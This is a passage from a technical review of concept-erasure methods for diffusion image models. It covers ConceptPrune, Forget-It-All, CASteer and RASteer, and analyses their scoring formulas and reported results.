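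*Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports a sharper cutoff. Intervening in the first 6 of 30 steps removed the target, whether or not the intervention continued, but starting after the sixth step did not reliably remove it. Stopping early also kept the details of retained characters such as SpongeBob.

Retraining on early steps is riskier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, applied Gandikota and colleagues' retraining method to different parts of the process:

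| Steps used in retraining | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 15.4 |
| First 70 percent | 90.4% | 69.7 |
| Last 70 percent | 85.9% | 15.2 |

An FID of 69.7 means that the images had deteriorated badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that the details that define a concept emerge only in later steps, so early training distorts the layout without reaching the target. Their results don't support the claim that early training misses the target, because it erased slightly more than training on the later steps did. The two ranges also share the middle 40 percent of steps, so the test can't isolate the early ones. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) erases concepts effectively by fine-tuning on only a few early steps, which suggests that early training can reach the target.

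The damage to image quality is still a serious concern. An intervention during generation can be limited to activations that resemble the target, but retrained weights affect every prompt, so a mistake in the steps that set the layout can spoil every image.

### When text and image share attention

Diffusion transformers such as Flux replace the U-Net with a stack of similar attention blocks. Flux's joint attention leaves no separate cross-attention output to compare, and its word vectors change from block to block. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that Flux also relies on the T5 text encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's, so edits designed around CLIP embeddings don't carry over directly. A method can still compare final outputs by subtracting two velocity estimates, as it would two noise estimates.

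Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a way to find the blocks that matter for a target. It measures how much each word adds to each image position. In a given block, the contribution of word $j$ to position $i$ is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_j W^{h}_o \right\|$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to word $j$, $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. They average this over all image positions, several prompts and several seeds, using only the words that name the target. The blocks with the highest averages are the candidates.

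The method uses matched prompts only to check the candidate blocks. For Batman, the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert" is paired with the neutral "a character walking through a desert". The model generates an image from the first prompt, but the candidate blocks receive the text input from the second. In Flux, this requires running both prompts in parallel and overwriting the Batman run's text vectors with the neutral run's in the candidate blocks. If Batman disappears from the image, those blocks were supplying the concept.

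This check provides stronger evidence than a large contrast because it involves changing the model's computation and observing the result. The ranking itself is less specific than a prompt contrast. It involves no subtraction, so the measured contribution of the word "Batman" includes whatever Batman shares with other costumed characters.

The number of blocks that matter varies a lot. In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, swapping the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80 percent of the artists tested. Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with a search over every run of six neighbouring blocks. The search weakened styles slightly more, lowering a style-similarity score by 0.081 compared with 0.070, but took about 28 times as long.

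They then used the ranking to unlearn the styles of 30 artists. For each artist, they retrained only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks so that the model would treat the artist's style as an ordinary painting. This removed the styles about as well as retraining the whole model. It also preserved other styles better, kept ordinary paintings closer to their prompts and worsened FID less. Training was 15 to 20 percent faster and used about 30 percent less memory.

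PixArt-α still has separate cross-attention layers, so this experiment doesn't establish that the same restriction works when text and image share attention. In Flux, Zarei and colleagues tested only the prompt swap, which removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. This suggests that information about animals is spread over more of Flux's 57 blocks. Removing horses from Flux would probably require editing many blocks, so there would be less benefit in restricting the edit to only some of them.

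## Scoring weights by the contrast and deleting them

Chavhan and colleagues' ConceptPrune and Deng and colleagues' Forget-It-All (FIA) use the prompt contrast to decide which weights to delete from the second feed-forward matrices. Both give every weight one score for the concept prompts and another for the base prompts, then zero the weights whose first score stands out against the second. Neither method trains the model, and the edited model generates images as quickly as the original.

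### A score from model compression

ConceptPrune borrows its score from Wanda, a method Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Wanda makes language models smaller by removing the weights that matter least. A weight's contribution to an output is the weight times its input, so its effect depends on the size of both. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input of 10 contributes 5 to the output, while a larger weight of 2 with an input of 1 contributes only 2.

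Wanda therefore scores the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over a set of sample texts, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is its norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row, where a row holds the weights that feed the same output. When Sun and colleagues used it to remove half the weights of a language model with 65 billion parameters, the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.0 to 66.7 percent. When they chose the weights by size alone, it fell to 62.7 percent.

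Unlearning reverses Wanda's method by deleting the weights with the highest scores. Wanda's success shows that a model can work without its low-scoring weights, but it doesn't show that the high-scoring ones produce a particular concept. Sun and colleagues also found that comparing scores within rows helped in language models but not in image classifiers, so it may not help in diffusion models either.

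### ConceptPrune step by step

Chavhan and colleagues apply the score to the second feed-forward matrix, whose inputs are the activations $h$. At each denoising step they collect the values of $h_j$ over all image positions and prompts, separately for the concept prompts and the base prompts. Every weight then has two scores:

$$S^{\text{concept}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|h^{\text{concept}}_j\|_2 \qquad S^{\text{base}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|h^{\text{base}}_j\|_2$$

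The rest of the method has four steps:

1. In each row, find the $k$ percent of weights with the highest concept scores.
2. Mark those whose concept score is higher than their base score.
3. Repeat this for each of the early denoising steps, usually the first 10, and combine the marks. One mark at any step is enough.
4. Set every marked weight to zero permanently.

In a row of 1,000 weights, $k = 2$ allows at most 20 marks per denoising step. Chavhan and colleagues use this value for objects and styles, and $k = 1$ for nudity. They chose $k$ by trying values from 0.5 to 5 percent and balancing erasure against the quality of unrelated images. The marked weights make up less than 3 percent of the matrices they edit and about 0.12 percent of the whole model.

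The comparison with the base prompts is less demanding than it looks. The weight's size appears in both scores and cancels out, so the condition in step 2 is simply

$$\|h^{\text{concept}}_j\|_2 > \|h^{\text{base}}_j\|_2$$

This comparison depends only on hidden unit $j$, and any margin is enough to pass. A unit with a norm of 9.0 on the golf ball prompts and 8.8 on the base prompts passes, although nearly all of its activity has nothing to do with golf balls. ConceptPrune then deletes any of its outgoing weights that are large enough to be in the top 2 percent of their rows. Combining the steps makes such mistaken deletions more likely, because a unit can pass at any of the ten steps.

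### What ConceptPrune removes

Even this simple comparison can separate a style from the subject of a picture. In Chavhan and colleagues' test on Van Gogh, the normal rule removed the style and kept the object. When they reversed the condition and deleted high-scoring weights that responded more strongly to the base prompts, the object disappeared and the style remained. The evidence is a few example images, but the experiment directly tests what the two groups of weights do.

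They also erased the Imagenette classes one at a time and generated 500 images per class. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 1.7 percent of images and the other nine classes in 85.9 percent. For UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, the figures were 2.7 and 80.2 percent.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that ConceptPrune preserves more than UCE, because Chavhan and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from earlier papers. Their 85.9 percent is also higher than the 78.2 percent that Gandikota and colleagues measured for the unedited model, which suggests that the test conditions differed. The first version of the ConceptPrune paper reported an average of 80.4 percent for the retained classes. Chavhan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

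The test also misses the collateral forgetting that Chavhan and colleagues noticed, in which erasing the English springer removed related dog breeds too. The springer is the only dog in Imagenette, and the other nine classes are things like churches and golf balls. The 80.1 percent accuracy on those classes therefore doesn't measure whether the model can still draw other spaniels.

Chavhan and colleagues did test neighbour concepts for painters. They erased Van Gogh's style and measured how well images in the styles of Monet, Dalí, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci matched their prompts. The average CLIP score was 30.2 for ConceptPrune and 30.3 for UCE. The two methods did about equally well, but the paper gives no score for the unedited model on this test, so we can't tell how much either method damaged the other styles.

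The same method can mark many of the same weights for prompts with little in common. In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) used it to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing pictures in its training data. Their concept prompts were captions known to trigger copies, and their base prompt was empty. For each set of ten captions, the method marked about 1 percent of the feed-forward weights, and the marked weights overlapped heavily from one set to another. Deleting the weights found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside it.

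The researchers conclude that memorisation has its own small region in the model. But some of the shared weights may instead respond to any detailed caption, because an empty base prompt cancels so little. If so, similar weights could appear in the masks for golf balls, churches and every other target, and deleting them would harm images in general.

### How FIA scores a weight

FIA keeps the idea of scoring weights on both sets of prompts but changes the score. Deng and colleagues argue that an input can be strong without contributing much to the output, because other inputs may cancel it. They therefore multiply Wanda's score by a measure of how closely the input follows the output:

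$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2 \cdot \frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|_2\,\|Y_i\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

$Y_i$ lists the values of output $i$ at the same positions as $X_j$, and $\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle$ is their inner product, the sum of the products at each position. The fraction is the absolute cosine similarity between $X_j$ and $Y_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

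If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the norm of the input cancels:

$$U_{ij} \approx |W_{ij}| \cdot \frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|Y_i\|_2}$$

The score is the size of the weight times the length of the input's projection onto the output.

A small example shows how $U$ differs from Wanda's score. Suppose there are two image positions and two inputs, each with a weight of 1. The first input is 3 and 4 at the two positions, and the second is 3 and −4, so their sum, the output, is 6 and 0. Both inputs have a norm of 5, so Wanda's score for each weight is 5. Their projections onto the output have a length of only 3, because the 4 and the −4 cancel out, so $U$ is 3 for each weight.

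The two scores add up to 6, the norm of the output. Without the absolute value signs, the scores in a row would always add up to the norm of the output, apart from any constant the layer adds, and each score would be that weight's exact share. With absolute values, a weight that opposes the output scores as highly as one that supports it, even though deleting the opposing weight can strengthen the output.

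### Subtracting the base prompts

FIA then compares the scores on the two sets of prompts. It computes $U$ for several generated samples of each and combines them into what Deng and colleagues call Contrastive Concept Saliency:

$$S = \max(0,\; \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the weight's mean score on the concept prompts, $\mu_b$ is its mean score on the base prompts, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of its base scores. Two invented weights show the effect:

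| | Mean on concept prompts | Mean on base prompts | Standard deviation on base prompts | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second weight | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second weight has much higher scores, but its increase of 0.2 is smaller than its usual variation between base samples. FIA therefore gives it a saliency of zero. A plain "higher than base" rule like ConceptPrune's would not filter it out, and its high score would probably put it in the top $k$ percent.

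The rule is strict because it uses the standard deviation, which measures how much individual samples vary and doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. A weight that reliably rises from 3.7 to 4.0 gets no saliency if its standard deviation is 0.5, even after a thousand samples. If the model spreads a concept thinly over many weights, FIA may miss most of them.

It is also unclear how much the last term contributes. With only one sample per prompt type, there is no spread to subtract, so the saliency should reduce to the plain difference. Yet Deng and colleagues' test of sample sizes found that one sample erased objects nearly as well as ten, with almost identical CLIP scores.

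Under either rule, the contrast determines which weights to delete, but deletion removes everything those weights do. The first weight in the table scores 3.2 when the prompt has no golf ball, and setting it to zero removes that contribution along with the extra 1.8. This is one way a well-chosen edit can still damage retained concepts.

### Combining the steps

FIA has a saliency for each weight at each denoising step and must reduce these to a single number. Deng and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing weights that respond strongly for only a moment, so they average two quantities:

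$$A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[S_t > \tau_t]$$

The first is the average saliency over $T$ steps. The second is the fraction of steps in which the weight's saliency exceeds a threshold $\tau_t$. FIA usually sets $\tau_t$ so that the top 5 percent of weights in the layer exceed it.

If a weight has a saliency of 1.2 at each of ten steps, always above the threshold, its combined score is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$. A second weight has a saliency of 12 at one step and zero at the others. Its average is also 1.2, but it exceeds the threshold only once, so its combined score is $0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65$. FIA ranks the steady weight higher, as intended.

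But the two quantities are on different scales, since the fraction lies between 0 and 1 while saliency grows with a layer's activations and weights. If every saliency were a hundred times larger, the two weights would score 60.5 and 60.05, and raising the second weight's spike by 1 percent would put it ahead. If every saliency were a hundred times smaller, the scores would depend almost entirely on the fraction. FIA may therefore select weights mainly by strength in some layers and mainly by persistence in others. Putting each layer's saliencies on a common scale before averaging would solve this.

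### Choosing weights by row and by layer

FIA selects a weight for deletion if its score is in the top $r_2$ percent of its row and also in the top $r_2$ percent of the whole layer. The row requirement prevents a few outputs from supplying all the selected weights, and the layer requirement excludes weights that stand out only because the rest of their row has low scores. The selected weights form the target's mask.

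Deng and colleagues set $r_2$ to 0.7 percent for seven of the Imagenette classes and to 3 percent for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps. They recommend the higher value when a first attempt fails to erase the target. They use 2 percent for artistic styles, except Van Gogh's, which needs 3 percent.

They compared the combined test with each of its parts by erasing ten objects:

| Selection | Accuracy on the erased objects | CLIP score |
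|---|---|---|
| Row and layer | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Row only | 2.4% | 29.67 |
| Layer only | 2.8% | 29.82 |

Selecting weights with both tests erased more than using either test alone, and had the lowest CLIP score. This is odd because, with the same $r_2$, the weights that pass both tests are a subset of those that pass either one, so the combined selection should delete fewer weights, erase less and do less damage. Perhaps the researchers used different values of $r_2$, or perhaps the larger masks overlapped more, which would lead FIA to spare more weights in its last step. The differences are small except for golf balls, where accuracy was 4.8 percent with both tests and 10.5 percent with the layer test alone.

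### Sparing weights that several targets share

When ConceptPrune erases several targets, it deletes every weight that any of them marks. Deng and colleagues found that doing the same with FIA's masks harmed image quality, because some weights respond to most of the targets and seem to help with images in general. FIA therefore counts how many of the $C$ targets have a given weight in their masks. It spares the weight if the count reaches

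$$\lceil \alpha C \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen share and the brackets mean rounding up. With ten targets and $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold is 6. FIA keeps a weight that appears in six or more masks and deletes one that appears in between one and five.

The effect is surprisingly large for so few weights. In the experiment with ten objects, the masks together contained 207,571 weights:

| Weights that FIA spares | Number spared | Accuracy on the erased objects | CLIP score |
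|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| In at least 8 of 10 masks | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| In at least 6 of 10 masks | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| In at least 4 of 10 masks | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

The unedited model's CLIP score was 31.42. Sparing 1,348 weights therefore recovered more than a third of the drop, but reduced erasure by 0.3 percentage points. Sparing just 127 weights recovered about a quarter of the drop. These weights may carry exceptionally large activations. Sun and colleagues describe a few such activations in language models, which stop working properly without them, but consider the phenomenon specific to language models.

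These counts also give some idea of how separate the targets are. About 80 percent of the weights appeared in just one mask, and 42,562 appeared in two or more. This is encouraging, but a tench (a freshwater fish), a church and a chain saw have little in common. Masks for a horse and a donkey would probably overlap much more. A weight that narrowly misses the cutoff for a second object also counts as unshared, even if generating that object depends on it.

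These counts are safer to use than the percentages that Deng and colleagues report alongside them, which are hard to interpret. For the 206,223 weights deleted at $\alpha = 0.6$, the column headed "percent" lists 0.061581. If this is a percentage, the total is about 335 million weights, and if it is a fraction, the total is about 3.3 million. The paper's conclusion states that FIA prunes fewer than 0.3 percent of weights, but doesn't make clear how this relates to either figure.

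### Where the sharing rule fails

The sharing rule doesn't work for a single target. With $C = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold rounds up to 1. Every weight in the only mask meets that threshold, so FIA as written would spare them all and delete nothing. Deng and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.6$ for explicit content but also say that one concept word, such as "naked", is enough. Presumably they skipped the sharing rule in that case, and anyone erasing one concept would have to do the same.

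Similar targets cause a different problem. If the targets are "naked" and "sexual", the threshold is 2, so FIA spares exactly the weights that respond to both words, which are probably the ones most worth deleting. Likewise, if someone erases ten dog breeds, FIA spares the weights that respond to most dogs, which may leave the model able to draw a generic dog.

This may also explain why styles need a higher threshold. Deng and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.6$ was enough for objects, but five painters needed 0.8. Painters probably share more weights than a fish and a church, so a low threshold would leave in place too much of what the edit should remove.

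The most serious limitation is that the rule compares the targets only with one another, not with retained concepts. Suppose the ten targets are a horse and nine household objects. A weight that helps to draw hooves will probably appear only in the horse's mask, so FIA deletes it, although the model also needs it for donkeys and cows. A natural remedy would be to compute a mask for donkeys and spare the weights in it, but that might leave too few weights in the horse's mask to erase horses.

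### Erasing several objects together

Deng and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two experiments. In one they erased all ten Imagenette classes together, and in the other they erased five (garbage truck, cassette player, tench, English springer and chain saw) and tried to keep the other five.

| Method | Accuracy, ten erased | CLIP score, ten erased | Accuracy, five erased | Accuracy, five kept |
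|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.3% | 31.42 | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| FIA | 1.9% | 29.56 | 2.1% | 76.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3% | 27.93 | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| UCE | 8.6% | 29.25 | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 38.6% | 30.12 | 26.6% | 72.2% |

FIA has the best balance in both experiments. It differs most from ConceptPrune on the classes that the model should keep. ConceptPrune did worst on gas pumps, which the classifier recognised in 22.5 percent of images, compared with 67.9 percent for FIA and 94.7 percent for the unedited model. Gas pumps may share weights with the trucks, cassette players and chain saws that the edit targeted, since all are manufactured objects with hard surfaces and visible parts.

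In the ten-class experiment, FIA without the sharing rule reached 1.6 percent accuracy and a CLIP score of 28.32, so its improvement in erasure over ConceptPrune comes from how it scores and selects weights. Most of the improvement in CLIP score comes from the sharing rule. Deng and colleagues didn't test their new score $U$ separately from the other changes, so Wanda's score might work just as well.

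Part of the advantage in erasure also comes from tuning. ConceptPrune's average of 7.3 percent includes 33.2 percent for golf balls, and without golf balls the average would be about 4.5 percent. Deng and colleagues ran the competing methods with their recommended settings, which for ConceptPrune means the same $k$ for every object, but they gave FIA a much larger $r_2$ for golf balls and two other difficult classes. A larger $k$ might also have helped ConceptPrune erase golf balls, though it would probably have made other images somewhat worse.

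Even for FIA, accuracy on the five retained classes was almost 18 percentage points lower than for the unedited model. The edit may not have caused the whole drop. The highest accuracy any method in the comparison achieved on the retained classes was 78.2 percent, and that method still drew recognisable targets in 58.5 percent of images. A method that changes so little should preserve more, which suggests that the edited and unedited models were tested slightly differently.

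In Chavhan and colleagues' own comparison on several objects at once, UCE erased more than ConceptPrune, with 4 percent accuracy on the erased classes compared with 7 percent. UCE also had the higher CLIP score, 31.0 compared with 29.9, while the FID scores were nearly equal. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the experiment, but in both studies ConceptPrune could erase several objects with a simple union of masks.

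### Styles and a larger model

FIA has a smaller advantage for artistic styles. Deng and colleagues erased five painters together and generated images from prompts that combined the title of an artwork with the artist's name:

| Method | CLIP score on the artists' prompts | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 42.10 | 14.5 | 31.34 |
| FIA | 27.45 | 16.7 | 30.56 |
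| ConceptPrune | 27.90 | 18.4 | 29.76 |
| UCE | 31.89 | 19.7 | 31.19 |

A low score on the artists' prompts indicates successful erasure, and FIA and ConceptPrune score almost the same. However, the score compares the image with the whole prompt, including the painting's title, so it also falls if the edited model no longer draws the subject. FIA did less damage to ordinary images.

Deng and colleagues also report that FIA lowered this score by any amount 83.4 percent of the time, and ConceptPrune 79.6 percent. This is a weak measure of success, because an edit that changed the pictures without affecting the style would still lower the score in about half of them by chance.

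FIA also works on SDXL. Erasing the ten Imagenette classes lowered accuracy from 91.5 percent to 3.2 percent with FIA and to 12.6 percent with UCE. FIA also had the better CLIP score, 30.46 compared with 29.71. The researchers compared FIA only with UCE because most other methods didn't support SDXL or worked very badly on it. Chavhan and colleagues likewise report that ConceptPrune erases painters' styles from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.0 more effectively than UCE does.

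### Cost and the number of targets

Computing a mask takes little time. Deng and colleagues measured 11 seconds for one concept, 113 seconds for ten and 339 seconds for thirty on a single graphics card, so the time grows in proportion to the number of concepts. A second comparison in the same paper lists about 1.4 minutes for one concept. Even that is short compared with retraining, which took up to 24.7 hours for one of the methods they tested.

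Image quality limits the number of concepts that can be erased long before computing time does. Deng and colleagues added 40 ImageNet classes, including horses, zebras, bicycles and pizzas, to the ten in Imagenette. Image quality fell for every method as the number of targets increased, but it fell most slowly with FIA. They judge that FIA can erase up to 45 objects before the FID and CLIP scores become unacceptable. They expect quality to fall further with hundreds of targets, because erasing more concepts requires deleting more weights.

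The sharing rule offers less protection on a long list than its results with ten objects suggest. With 50 targets and $\alpha = 0.6$, FIA spares a weight only if it appears in at least 30 masks. The list contains nine animals, so a weight that helps to draw all nine and nothing else on the list falls well below the threshold. FIA deletes it, which may also impair the model's ability to draw animals outside the list.

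Erasure improved with longer lists of targets for FIA, ConceptPrune and UCE. For FIA and ConceptPrune, which delete weights, this may be partly due to collateral forgetting. Each new mask removes some weights that earlier targets also used, and the resulting damage to those targets counts as success. The same damage to a retained concept would count as failure, but this design could detect it only through the general FID and CLIP scores.

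Rewriting weights may work better than deleting them when there are many concepts to remove. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng et al. (2026) calculate the new weights directly with a formula. They report that their method can remove up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method while keeping image quality acceptable.

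## Subtracting or replacing the concept's activations during generation

Deleting a weight affects every image the model generates, whether or not the target concept is in it. Correcting the activations during generation leaves the weights unchanged and lets the correction depend on the image. If the target is horses, the correction could in principle be large where a horse is taking shape and zero in an image of a church.

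### Building a steering vector

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, correct the output of every cross-attention layer with a steering vector, an averaged prompt contrast that serves as a direction. They compute the vectors for a target in five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. For the cartoon dog Snoopy, one pair is "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). The subjects come from the list of ImageNet classes.
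2. Generate an image from each prompt, using the same seed within a pair, and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
3. Average the saved outputs over all image positions and all pairs, separately for the concept prompts and the base prompts.
4. Subtract the base average from the concept average for each layer and step.
5. Scale each difference to length one.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so 50 denoising steps give 800 vectors for one target. Gaintseva and colleagues use 50 pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for a broader target such as nudity. In their tests on Snoopy, using more than 50 pairs made little difference.

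This template only adds to the base prompt, so it avoids the problem of a background object moving to the centre of the picture. The vector can still contain more than the target. To see what their vectors represent, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the cross-attention outputs with the vectors alone, so the model had no other instructions. The vector for Snoopy produced pictures of a boy with Snoopy. Prompts such as "fish with Snoopy" don't mention a boy, so he probably comes from the model's own associations with the character. Subtracting this vector may therefore also suppress some of what the model needs to draw cartoon boys.

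### Subtracting the vector

Let $c$ be the output of a cross-attention layer at one image position, and let $f$ be the steering vector for that layer and step. CASteer replaces $c$ with

$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(\langle f, c\rangle,\,0)\,f$$

The inner product $\langle f, c\rangle$ measures how far $c$ extends along $f$, which gives an estimate of how much of the target is present at that position. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the subtraction. At $\beta = 1$ the subtraction removes the component along $f$, and at $\beta = 2$ it reverses that component, so 10 becomes −10. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta = 2$ because a reversal leaves the length of $c$ unchanged.

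CASteer takes the maximum of the inner product and zero, so it changes a position only when the product is positive. This should preserve other content because a position without the target should have little or no component in the direction of $f$. In an example from SDXL, the products were high where Snoopy appeared and low everywhere in pictures of a dog and of the cartoon character Pikachu. Without the maximum, reversal with $\beta = 2$ would also turn a component of −10 into 10, which could add Snoopy to a position that had no trace of him.

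Scaling the subtraction by the inner product was essential. When Gaintseva and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed multiple of the vector everywhere, Snoopy mostly remained. Doubling the multiple from 1 to 2 removed only slightly more of him and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse more than CASteer did.

### CASteer's results

The main test of precision is to erase Snoopy and check five other concepts. This table gives some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP scores are on a larger scale than those in earlier tables. FID here compares the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's, so a low value means the edit changed little.

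| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP score, Mickey | FID, Mickey | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| CASteer with gate | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| CASteer without gate | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 48.3 | 58.0 | 121.0 | 68.3 | 49.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 14.5 | 10.1 |

CASteer removes Snoopy about as well as Gandikota and colleagues' retraining method and damages Mickey less. But DoCo, another method that trains the model, removes nearly as much of Snoopy and changes the other characters far less. The gate lowers the FID for Mickey by only 3.4 points and doesn't change the FID for dogs.

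CASteer erases a target more reliably than DoCo when the prompt describes the target without naming it. The evidence is a set of example images in which the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" often still produced Mickey after DoCo had erased him, but rarely after CASteer had. Gaintseva and colleagues also ran a user study comparing CASteer with SPM, which trains a small add-on for each target. Participants compared images generated from two indirect descriptions of Mickey and judged that CASteer's image contained less of him in 84 percent of 185 comparisons. They chose SPM's image in 2 percent and saw no Mickey in either image in the rest.

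CASteer's style tests used the vision-language model GPT-4o to judge whether each picture was in the named artist's style. Erasing Van Gogh reduced the share of "yes" answers from 95 to 25 percent for Van Gogh prompts, and from 95 to 86 percent for four other famous artists. Erasing the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan reduced it from 80 to 5 percent for McKernan prompts, with almost no change for four other modern artists. CASteer also cut nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 646 to 7 without worsening FID on ordinary captions.

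Broad targets were harder to suppress. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the steering vectors for seven kinds of inappropriate content to suppress them all together. A classifier still flagged 25.6 percent of the resulting images, compared with 48.9 percent for the unedited model. Averaging may partly explain this, because each kind of content contributes only a seventh of the combined vector.

### Where the gate fails

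Wu and colleagues found that, at its default threshold of zero, the gate opened for 65 percent of activations from retained concepts and stayed closed for 21 percent of those from the target. With a higher threshold, it opened for fewer retained activations but missed more of the target's. In one of their examples, plain steering to erase the video game character Sonic also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

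The 65 percent is less serious than it sounds, because a slightly positive product causes only a slight subtraction. Some of the missed target activations may be background, where there is nothing to remove. Still, the gate is clearly a poor detector. If activations were scattered evenly around zero, any direction would have a positive product with about half of them.

Zero is also an arbitrary threshold. The steering vector is the difference between two averages, and base activations can easily have a positive product with it. One could instead set a separate threshold for each layer and step, halfway between the typical products for concept and base prompts. That would correct an offset shared by all activations, but it couldn't separate Sonic from Snoopy if their activations had the same product with the vector.

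### Removing the shared part of the direction

RASteer, Wu and colleagues' own method, changes the direction itself. It first computes a steering vector for each retained concept in the same way as for the target. These vectors span a subspace, which contains every direction that can be made by adding and scaling them. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. The part of the target's vector that lies inside it is

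$$s = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad a_i = \langle u_i, f\rangle$$

This is the part that the target shares with the retained concepts. Its squared length measures the overlap:

$$o = \sum_i a_i^2$$

An overlap of 0 means that the target's vector is perpendicular to all the retained ones, and an overlap of 1 means that it lies entirely within their subspace. RASteer removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the shared part and scales the result back to length one:

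$$d = \frac{f - \lambda s}{\|f - \lambda s\|}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - o$$

It then steers with $d$ instead of $f$ in both the gate and the subtraction. At $\lambda = 0$, this is CASteer. At $\lambda = 1$, which Wu and colleagues call full projection, $d$ has no component in the retained subspace, so steering cannot change an activation that lies within that subspace.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the horizontal axis, $(1, 0)$, is the direction of a retained concept, and the target's steering vector is $f = (0.8, 0.6)$. The target produces the activation $(8, 6)$ and the retained concept produces $(10, 0)$. We set the strength to $\beta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

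With plain steering, the inner product for the retained activation is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. Subtracting $8f = (6.4, 4.8)$ moves the activation from $(10, 0)$ to $(3.6, -4.8)$, a serious distortion. Full projection keeps only the vertical part of $f$, and scaling to unit length gives $d = (0, 1)$. With the adaptive rule, the overlap is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so $\lambda = 0.36$. The horizontal part of $f$ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.512, and scaling to unit length gives $d \approx (0.65, 0.76)$.

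| Rule | Direction | Target (8, 6) becomes | Retained (10, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (3.6, −4.8) |
| Full projection | (0, 1) | (8, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Adaptive rule | (0.65, 0.76) | (1.7, −1.4) | (5.8, −4.9) |

Full projection protects the retained concept perfectly but leaves most of the target in place. The adaptive rule removes most of the target but still moves the retained activation by 6.5 units, only 19 percent less than the 8 units for plain steering.

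The protection is much better when the overlap is small. If the target's vector were $(0.3, 0.95)$, the overlap would be about 0.09, and the adaptive rule would move the retained activation by 0.3 units instead of 3. RASteer therefore protects retained concepts least when the overlap is greatest, which is when they are most at risk. Wu and colleagues designed it this way because removing a large shared part would leave too little of the direction to erase the target.

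### RASteer's results

Wu and colleagues ran CASteer and RASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to measure how often each concept was still recognisable:

| Erased target | Concept in the prompt | Unedited model | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Snoopy | 98.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Snoopy | Mickey | 99.6% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Snoopy | SpongeBob | 99.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Snoopy | Pikachu | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
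| Van Gogh | Van Gogh | 99.6% | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| Van Gogh | Picasso | 99.2% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Van Gogh | Rembrandt | 96.2% | 91.7% | 97.1% |
| Van Gogh | Hokusai | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

RASteer preserves the other characters and painters better than CASteer in nearly every case. The difference is larger in FID, which also rises when images change but the character stays recognisable. When Snoopy was erased, images of Mickey had an FID of 180 with CASteer and 82 with RASteer.

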